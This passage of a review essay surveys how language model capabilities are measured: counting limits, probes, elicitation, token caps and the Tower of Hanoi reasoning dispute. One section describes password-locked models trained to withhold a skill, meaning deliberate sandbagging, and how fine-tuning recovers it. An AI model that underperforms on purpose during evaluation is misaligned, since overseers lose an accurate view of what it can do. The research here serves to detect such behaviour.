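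These experiments give good evidence about how models count successfully but less about why counting fails, since most patches were made within the range where it works. In the three models that responded to the shift, the effect nearly disappeared beyond their counting limits.

### Information that a probe can read but a model doesn't use

Venkatesh's Llama model, which wrote 14 for a row of ten apples while its vectors contained the right count, is one of many cases in which a probe does better than the model. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, measured this gap for a different ability. They took requests that a user might make to an AI assistant and asked three questions about each:

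- Does the request need information from outside the conversation and the model's own knowledge?
- Does it need any calculation or other processing?
- Does it change something, such as by making a booking?

Researchers trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes answered all three questions correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. When the researchers described the categories to the same models and gave them four examples, the models answered all three correctly for only 54% to 69%.

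A probe can succeed where the model fails because the probe has its own weights. Suppose a network's final vector is (3, 7), where the second number is the correct count, but every output token's score depends only on the first number. A probe that reads the second number gets the count right every time, but the model can't, because changing the 7 to an 8 would have no effect on its answer. To use the count, the model needs weights in its later layers that respond to it and raise the score of the correct output token.

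High probe accuracy can also come from the wording of the requests. Choo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words in each request, and it was 83% accurate. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the word classifier's accuracy fell to 39% and the probes' fell to between 58% and 62%. The models' vectors therefore contain information beyond word choice, but the probes' advantage over the word classifier on ordinary requests is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

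The comparison with the models' own answers is not entirely fair either, because the probes learned from 1,600 labels while the models saw only four examples, and some of the definitions are unusual. "Find a hotel", for instance, counts as changing nothing even if the user intends to book. For Llama 3.1 8B, almost the whole gap came from the first two questions. On the third, the model's direct answers were correct 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the probe. Choo and colleagues note that other prompts or further training might close the gap, and that they did not test whether models use this information when choosing tools.

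A successful probe gives limited help in judging whether a model is incapable of a task. If the exact count is readable in layer 10, the first 10 layers have enough depth, width and precision to compute it. The failure must arise after that layer, perhaps from weights that training could change. An unsuccessful probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read.

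### Counting eight numbers with thousands of dimensions

Yehudai and colleagues also tested finished models, and attributed the models' failures to the transformer architecture. They tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Phi 3.5 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, and the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each prompt gave a list of numbers, stated its length and asked how many times one of the numbers appeared. The models had to reply with just a number, so they could not write out steps.

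The lists had 5 to 30 entries and 2, 4 or 8 distinct numbers. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the lists grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 made far smaller errors, but these also tended to grow with length, and to grow faster when the list had more distinct numbers. Yehudai and colleagues call the remaining trend "an inherent property of the architecture rather than a symptom of poor training data".

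The paper's own theorems support the opposite conclusion. The histogram method counts perfectly if the width is at least as large as the vocabulary, and the four models have widths of roughly 2,000 to 3,000, more than 200 times the largest number of distinct values in a list. Even if the values came from a pool of 1,000, as part of the appendix suggests, the network would have enough dimensions to give each value its own.

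The models' full vocabularies are much larger than their widths, so their token vectors can't all be at right angles. But the task only requires the network to keep a few numbers apart, and crowding elsewhere in the vocabulary doesn't prevent that. The theorem about crowded tokens guarantees an error only for the two closest vectors, and at these widths it doesn't guarantee even that.

The differences between the models suggest that training matters. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the better results of Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 to training on code, mathematics and logic. The four models differ in other ways too, and each point in the results is based on only 10 lists, so the test can't isolate the cause. But if transformers of similar size differ this much, we can't infer what the architecture allows from the worst results.

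The researchers also let Gemma 2 2B reason in writing, and it still failed more often on longer lists. In two cases, it used a method that would have worked but carried it out badly. In one, it wrote a Python program, made up its output and answered 10 instead of 11. In the other, it went through the list item by item but inserted an extra 2, and so counted seven instead of six.

### Retrieval and copying

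The median model in Dai and Fan's revised study lost count after using 0.045% of its context window, so a long input alone does not explain the failure. Three models could also follow chains of pointers up to several times as long as their counting capacities. Each entry in such a chain names the next one to look up, and the models could write down a named value at each step and find it again.

Copying a row of identical items is harder than copying a row of different ones because nothing distinguishes one item from the next. Both models copied a few hundred identical items exactly, then made the same kinds of errors as in counting. Both could copy longer rows than they could count, so copying errors can't account for all the miscounts.

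Retrieval scores can still be very low on long texts. But in the million-token test by Gollapudi and colleagues, changing the model's attention greatly raised its score, so the first score was a poor guide to what a similar network could do.

### From single answers to long sequences of steps

Models can also fail tests of easy questions because they make occasional errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models scored much lower when they had to succeed across repeats and variants than on a single try. A model that had a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, with independent errors, would get all four prompts in a family right 88.5% of the time, so scattered errors could explain most of the drop.

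Errors matter more in tasks with many steps. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested 12 models on puzzles that involve rearranging a row of 8, 12 or 16 elements by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the fewest swaps that can solve it. The models could write out their reasoning, and any sequence of swaps that reached the target counted as correct. The researchers define the deterministic horizon as the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%, and found values between 19 and 31.

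They then compared several ways of helping the models on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 17% to 42% correct |
| Encouragement to reason at greater length | 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points better |
| The model is told the optimal number of swaps | 3.6 to 6.9 points better |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions (Llama 3.1 8B only) | 0.9 points better |
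| Access to a program that solves the puzzle | 76% to 94% correct |

The researchers see the small gains from prompting and fine-tuning as evidence of an architectural ceiling. Their explanation is that attention becomes more spread out as the reasoning gets longer, so the model has more trouble retrieving the current state of the row. They fitted this error rate for the *i*-th step of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

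$$\varepsilon(i)=0.02+0.001\,i.$$

The chance of an error is thus about 2% at the start and 4% by step 20. Adding up these rates gives an approximate limit on the chance of completing *d* steps without an error,

$$P(d)\approx e^{-0.02d-0.0005d^2},$$

which falls to 50% at about 22 steps. But 50% is an arbitrary threshold. The same curve falls to 95% at 2.4 steps and to 10% at 51. If all the error rates were a tenth as large, the 50% point would move to about 99 steps. The curve describes a gradual loss of reliability, and nothing special happens to the model at step 22.

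The architecture allows longer solutions. If only neighbours in the row can swap places, a simple method that always reaches the target is to keep swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to it. For example, swapping the first two letters of BADC and then the last two gives ABCD. A model that wrote out the whole row after each swap would need about 1,000 tokens for 60 swaps of 16 elements, and would only have to compare neighbours at each step.

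Guo and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their theoretical case. Their limit on how many states one attention layer can distinguish is about 2¹⁸⁴²⁵ for estimated GPT-4o dimensions, while a row of 16 elements has only about 2⁴⁴ arrangements. They therefore say that total capacity is not what limits the models. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the rise in error that their theoretical model requires, and they did not measure the process that would have to account for the rest.

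They also report that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's width. The evidence is four models with only three different widths, and a formula based on parameter count fits at least as well. OpenAI's o3-mini had a longer horizon than the larger o3 (31 against 29), which the researchers attribute to its reasoning strategy. If strategy can extend the horizon, the architecture alone does not determine it.

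Fine-tuning is the most direct test of a ceiling, but Guo and colleagues tried it on only one model, with 5,000 examples. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, a network learned almost nothing about four-hop questions from a million examples but answered them perfectly after two million. A small gain from 5,000 examples therefore doesn't show that more data would fail. The success with a solver is weaker evidence than it looks, because the solver does the whole search and the model only passes on the puzzle and the answer.

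Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, which has the same title as the conference paper, makes a much stronger claim. Its abstract describes a proof that "no amount of training" moves the ceiling, and says the ceiling depends only on layer count and width. The conference paper gives the same range of 19 to 31 steps, but describes its formula for width as an empirical trend and says larger fine-tuning experiments are needed to separate limits on capacity from limits on data. A universal ceiling of about 30 steps would also be hard to reconcile with the constructions for written reasoning, in which a small idealised network can keep composing permutations for as long as it has room to write.

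## Elicitation experiments: the same model under other conditions

No experiment could show that "no amount of training" would help a model, because an evaluator can try only some training and some prompts. Showing that a specific change helps is much easier. An elicitation experiment keeps the model and the task fixed, changes one condition, such as the prompt format or the token budget, and checks whether the failure disappears. If it does, the model can do the task under the new condition. Otherwise, the evaluator learns only that this change did not help.

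A success doesn't count if it comes from a lucky guess or from a prompt that supplies the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second case with translating French words. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not. The paper defines a model as possessing a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well on typical inputs. This makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because someone may later find a better prompt.

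*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a case in which tools, written reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. It also notes that further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which an evaluator has tried hard enough.

### Letters inside tokens

Letter counting suits this kind of experiment because the network receives tokens rather than individual letters. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to count one letter in random strings of a's and b's. Because they couldn't change the tokenizer, they varied how the strings were formatted. The tokenizer splits an unbroken string into chunks of about two to four letters. Adding spaces or commas between the letters breaks up these chunks, but each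 letter often shares a token with its separator. Using quotation marks and commas together gives each letter its own token.

The researchers switched off the model's tools and tested it on 1,000 strings in each length range. The model either answered immediately or followed a prompt to write a running count. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly.

| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 30–40 letters, running count |
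|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

For the longer strings, putting each letter in its own token raised accuracy only from 6.4% to 7.9%, and the running count alone lowered it to 2.0%. The two changes together raised it to 56.1%. An evaluator who had tried the changes only separately would have concluded that neither helped.

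When the model wrote a running count for unbroken strings, its wrong answers were always too low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model has not learned which letters some tokens contain. For example, it will miscount if it has not learned that the token "abaa" contains three a's and a b. The original test therefore depends on two abilities, spelling out tokens and counting.

Separators also make the text longer and more like a list, so this experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of tokenization. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the a's correctly in 51% of the longer unbroken strings and 91% of those with commas, but only 87% of those with both commas and quotation marks. The researchers suspect that the extra tokens made its reasoning too long. Larni and colleagues' newer comparison of random strings with English words also suggests that tokenization matters.

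Even when every letter has its own token, accuracy can depend on which letter the model is counting. In strings of 80 to 100 letters tokenized this way, GPT-4o mini counted the z's correctly 62% of the time and the e's 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the embeddings of common letters carry more unrelated information, which could interfere with attention.

They also argue that transformers can't count without written steps because they are confined to TC0, but counting is itself in TC0.

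Written reasoning helped GPT-4o mini in Zhang and colleagues' study far more than it helped most models in Dai and Fan's, where the median change in counting capacity was zero. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues told the model exactly what to write at each step. Their strings also mixed two letters, which makes it easier to keep track of position than in a row of identical items.

### Replies that end before the answer

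Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may write. If a reply reaches the limit before it gives an answer, scoring software may mark it wrong. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) recorded such replies separately. They gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models 150 mathematics problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions, and capped each reply at 2,048 tokens.

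On the mathematics problems, 49 of Qwen's 450 replies ended at the cap without an answer. The software rejected 77 Qwen replies in total, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent errors were missing answers. Yang and Hou did not rerun these problems with a higher cap, so we can't tell how many the models would have solved.

For DeepSeek, only 5 of 300 mathematics replies ended this way. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, all five included an answer, and the software marked three of them correct. Overall accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The cap left no science reply from either family without an answer. A cap can therefore explain many of one model's failures and almost none of another's. An evaluator can easily check this by counting the replies that end early.

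Scoring was a bigger problem for DeepSeek. Yang and Hou showed three AI judges 164 mathematics answers that the software had rejected, 140 of them from DeepSeek. All three judges accepted 118 of them. At the lower cap, counting such answers as correct moved DeepSeek from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead. The judges can be wrong. They also reviewed a much larger share of DeepSeek's rejected replies than of Qwen's, although most of the unreviewed Qwen replies contained no answer.

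Token limits matter most when a task has a proven minimum reasoning length or requires a very long answer, as in the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

### Reading probabilities instead of asking

A model's probabilities can also show knowledge that its replies don't. To test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, an evaluator can enter "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". The evaluator can instead quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next, but then the model also has to understand the question and report its own prediction.

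Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions. They tested six models from Google's Flan-T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Reading probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question does not prove that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge.

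The linguist Roni Katzir has argued against separating a model's competence from its performance in this way. He argues that a person who makes a grammatical slip can correct it with more time, but that extra time and resources don't help a language model. This is true of a single forward pass on a fixed input. But one prompt may not reveal everything the weights can do, and intermediate tokens are an extra resource that often helps.

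Psychologists face a similar problem with young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning sums into stories adds task demands to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with the more demanding method of asking it questions about language, and choosing between given answers with the more demanding task of replying freely. The less demanding methods generally gave higher scores. This advantage was greatest for small models, and its relationship with size was statistically significant in three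 of the four areas tested. The less demanding methods also revealed abilities earlier in the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. A demanding test can therefore make an ability seem to appear only in larger models when smaller ones already have some of it.

Lowering a test's demands can also make a model look more capable than it is. On trick questions, small models were slightly more likely to give the correct answer than the intuitive wrong one, but they were more likely still to give other, stranger answers. A forced choice between the correct and intuitive answers would credit them with an answer they probably would not have written.

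Probabilities don't always reveal a hidden ability, either. In the Gemma model that Dai and Fan examined, a wrong number sometimes scored higher than the correct count once the row was too long. Outsiders also can't use this method on a commercial model unless its provider discloses the probabilities.

### Splitting the count or using code

If a model loses count at 50 letters, an evaluator can cut a row of 500 into 20 rows of 25, ask for the length of each and add up the answers. If the model were 99% accurate on each short row and its errors were independent, all 20 answers would be right about 82% of the time. But this would mainly show that the model can count to 25, because the evaluator has done the hardest part, keeping one's place in a long row.

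The result would mean more if the model divided the row itself, for example by copying it out in numbered groups. This is at least plausible, since two models could copy longer rows than they could count. The running count in Zhang and colleagues' experiment uses the same idea with only one letter in each group.

With a code tool, a model can count using one line of Python, but it has to call the tool, write the line and copy the text into it correctly. In Yehudai and colleagues' test, Gemma 2 2B wrote a program but made up the program's output. A real interpreter would have removed that source of error.

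Zhang and colleagues disabled tools to prevent cheating, which makes sense for studying what a network can do on its own. But for someone who wants an AI system to count the entries in a file, a test without tools is misleading. If the system gets the right answer by running code, then it can count, but this doesn't show that the network could have counted without the tool.

### Repeated tries and lucky guesses

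Evaluators can also ask the same question many times and record whether any answer is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Counting a model as successful if any of several attempts is correct can reveal an ability that it uses unreliably, but it also rewards guessing. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the correct answer 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues put the chance of guessing the count in their longer strings at 3% to 4%. At 4%, 50 guesses would include the right count 87% of the time.

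A single success is informative only if guessing is very unlikely to produce it. One correct copy of a random 50-digit number is strong evidence of an ability to copy, even after a thousand failures. For short answers, the evaluator should compare the success rate with the rate expected from guessing.

Another option is to take the most common answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct one. If the right count appears in 40% of replies and no wrong count appears in more than 20%, a vote among enough replies will almost always be right. But when the most common answer is wrong, voting makes the error more frequent. Many of Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong counts were exactly 100 too low, and a vote among such answers would return the same wrong count.

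### Restoring a skill with a few examples

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a test after fine-tuning is, strictly speaking, a test of a different model. If the model succeeds, it may have had the skill all along or learned it from the fine-tuning examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and much worse when it didn't, so they knew the skill was present. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the performance returned. These models are simplified stand-ins for any model with a hidden ability, including one that deliberately withholds it during a test.

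On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good example often restored most of the lost performance. For these tasks, 512 examples worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject often restored performance in others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each subject.

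The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed well below its original level however many examples the researchers used. In another experiment, they gave no examples and only rewarded correct answers, which worked well for programming but poorly for mathematics when the model began by imitating a very weak model, because it produced too few correct solutions to reward. An evaluator who saw only these failures might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

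Skills that are hidden for other reasons may be harder to restore. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of their models on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to restore. In a simpler test, small networks that had learned to depend on the password from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to restore the skill as networks that learned this dependence later.

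*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that an even smaller change, writing the start of a password-locked model's reply, recovers part of the skill without any examples or training.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters of an ordinary pretrained model can close up to half of the performance gap between it and a fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That is far too little to store a complex new skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the other weights.

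### When fine-tuning reveals a skill and when it teaches one

Scores before and after fine-tuning don't show whether a skill is new, because a hidden skill and a missing one can produce the same initial score. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much useful information the model absorbs from the fine-tuning examples.

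They measure information by surprise. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, that answer carries 3 bits of surprise, since 8 is 2³. Let $\ell_i$ be the surprise of the *i*-th training answer just before the model learns from it, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the average surprise of new answers after training. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

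Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and each model's surprise falls from 4 bits per answer to 1. The first model's surprise falls to 1 immediately after the first example, so its EDL is 3 bits. The second model's surprise falls steadily over all 100 examples, so its EDL is 150 bits. The first model probably needed only a hint about which of its existing skills to use, while the second absorbed 50 times as much information.

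One example can be enough of a hint because a prompt may be ambiguous. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can produce all three may need only one example to learn which kind of answer the evaluator wants.

A skill with many separate parts takes longer to teach. If a task involves 100 equally common concepts and the model has to see each one at least once, random sampling takes about 519 examples on average. Each new example can become more useful as the model gets close to covering them all. Yao and colleagues' network succeeded late and suddenly on four-hop questions, which looks more like teaching than elicitation.

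A fast early gain doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, since it may only have learned the answer format. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer, not phrases such as "The answer is". The EDL also depends on the training method, and the examples in the paper are deliberately simple. In experiments with language models, however, *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits from a single example can often bring a model to a large share of its best performance when it already has the skill.

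One round of fine-tuning can both elicit knowledge a model already has and teach it new facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned to match medical terms with their catalogue codes. Among the pairs the model already partly knew, it learned the best-known ones first, mostly after about four to eight passes through the data. When the model already gives the correct code some probability, training has to raise that probability less than when the model starts from nothing.

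The distinction matters for claims about a particular model, but less for claims about its architecture, since suitable weights exist in either case.

### Older models and missing settings in published evaluations

Many published evaluations leave out the details readers need to judge how well the researchers elicited a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields.

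On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

The exact size of the median gap is uncertain because most papers don't report when the tests took place. The audit generally assumes they took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points.

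Papers also rarely reported model settings. Among those with accessible full text, only 21% of papers on models that can reason said whether reasoning was on, and only 6% of papers on models that can use tools said whether tools were available. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the specific models tested.

Several weak settings can add up. If nine settings each reduce performance by a tenth, independently of one another, only 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor also give an example in which nine changes reduce a programming benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The example is only an illustration, because just three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and those three also switch to an older model.

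The audit covers both positive and negative conclusions, and does not report how many claims of incapacity depend on old models or weak elicitation. Papers with negative conclusions did not use models significantly further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. But using an old model weakens a negative conclusion more than a positive one. Newer models can usually do what a model from 2023 could, despite exceptions such as the shorter counting limit of Claude Opus 4.7, but a 2023 model's failure reveals little about the models of 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the evaluations with newer models or better settings, so it is unknown how many of the negative conclusions would change.

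## Two disputed claims that models cannot reason past a limit

In the summer of 2025, two papers claimed to find limits on what language models can work out. One reported that models solved small puzzles but failed larger ones, and the other relied on a theorem from 1965. Journalists presented both as evidence of a limit on AI. But much of the first result is consistent with small errors accumulating, and the theorem in the second applies to something much narrower than AI agents.

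### Four puzzles of growing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate tokens before they answer. The researchers, who worked at Apple, chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
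- In Checker Jumping, it swaps *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row that has one empty space.
- In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, it rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

A simulator checked every move. One illegal move made the whole solution wrong, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest. The main models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each got 25 tries at each size. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens per try.

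| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy broke down | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 9 disks | 127 to 511 moves |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 moves |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 moves |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks or fewer | grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks |

As the puzzles grew, the models at first generated more reasoning tokens. Near the point of collapse they generated fewer, although they were mostly far below the token cap. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

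They also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and it did not help. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the moves, because the algorithm determines every move. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence of this, because the pseudocode for that puzzle tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search.

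### The replies, and their own mistakes

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of the objections was clearly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and scored them as failures. They removed these cases from the revised paper. Their main finding on this puzzle still holds, because most of the models were already failing at three pairs.

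Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. The shortest solution for *N* disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write. A twelve-disk solution therefore takes about 41,000 tokens, and a thirteen-disk solution takes about 82,000, which is over the cap. No model could have passed the test with thirteen disks, and the revised paper leaves out tests with more than twelve. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the cap can't explain why models failed at eight disks.

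An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at about seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. Readers pointed out that they don't. That version also stated 5 tokens per move, while its formulas used 10. The corrected comment suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some incomplete answers and part of the drop in reasoning effort, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came within about the first 100 moves of a 1,023-move solution.

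Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise. Writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it could carry out the 32,767 moves itself.

### How small errors compound

A sudden collapse doesn't require an output limit or a failure to understand the puzzle. Suppose a model gets each move wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of solving *N* disks is

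$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2^N-1}.$$

| Disks | Moves | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. With a 0.1% chance of error per move, the model's success rate falls from 60% with nine disks to 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and under 2% with twelve. On a graph against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the error rate per move hasn't changed.

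The published numbers roughly fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which implies an error rate of about 0.67% per move. At that rate, the formula gives a 3% success rate for nine disks and a 43% chance of failing all 25 tries. With an error rate near 1%, the first mistake would come at around move 100 on average, which is about where the models went wrong with ten disks.

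Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. But the most probable token can be wrong too. Each number of disks also has only one starting position, so without sampling the model should give much the same answer every time. Repeated failures then amount to little more than one failed answer, which is unremarkable from a model that succeeds 18% of the time with sampling.

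Occasional independent errors don't explain all of the results. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, so a model that fails 90% of the time must be getting about 19% of its moves wrong, which is too many to be occasional slips. In one reasoning trace, Claude reported a rule violation where there was none. Claude also made its first Hanoi error before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. If those figures are averages over 25 tries, the difference is too large to be luck, and the error rate must depend on the size of the puzzle. Independent errors also don't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

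### Repeating the tests

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases of River Crossing. The model had little trouble with three pairs, where the Apple team's models had failed, and it solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. (The paper's discussion describes larger groups with the same boat as easier, although by its own criterion they have no solution.) Since another transformer solves the three-pair puzzle, the earlier failures on it are little evidence about transformers in general.

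For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted the model from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of each answer was not the main obstacle. They concluded that the model has an intrinsic weakness on such problems. But eight disks still require at least 255 moves in total, and one error still ruins the solution. A second setup, in which two copies of the model took turns, did worse and often repeated cycles of legal moves, which looks more like poor planning than accumulating errors.

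To separate the two, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt gives a list of common words, each with a number. Each turn names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer immediately, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

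Their accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Inserting wrong totals into the history made later answers worse, which showed that the models' own mistakes were part of the cause. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Errors are therefore not always independent, and a model that has made a mistake can then do worse than the simple formula predicts.

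Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a reasoning model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Additions can be done in any order, so these figures don't count steps that must be done one after another. The researchers describe their results as observations about current models, not as inherent properties of transformers.

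*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) returns to the Tower of Hanoi with an almost mechanical version of the task. Every puzzle had ten disks, randomly labelled so that a memorised solution would be useless, and the model had to give only the first *c* moves. The prompt explained how to find which disk to move by writing the move's number in binary and locating the last 1. For example, move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew.

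They found that independent errors fit such curves poorly. In their account, small errors in attention build up over the text, and the model picks a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the error can point. For *q* = 2 it is

$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where *a* is the accuracy. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Compared with independent errors, the curve stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster, so it looks even more like a cliff.

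The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fitted again when the prompt specified a method, which suggests that the model had been using different methods at different problem lengths. But a good fit is limited evidence for the proposed cause, because a different assumption about how errors add up fitted about as well, and the researchers did not measure attention inside the models.

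### A million moves without an error

If small errors cause the collapse, then correcting them at each move should prevent it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, in the following way:

1. Each call to the model receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns one move and the resulting position.
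2. Software discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such replies are wrong more often.
3. The software repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and passes the winning position to the next call.

Suppose each reply is right with probability *p* and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

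$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

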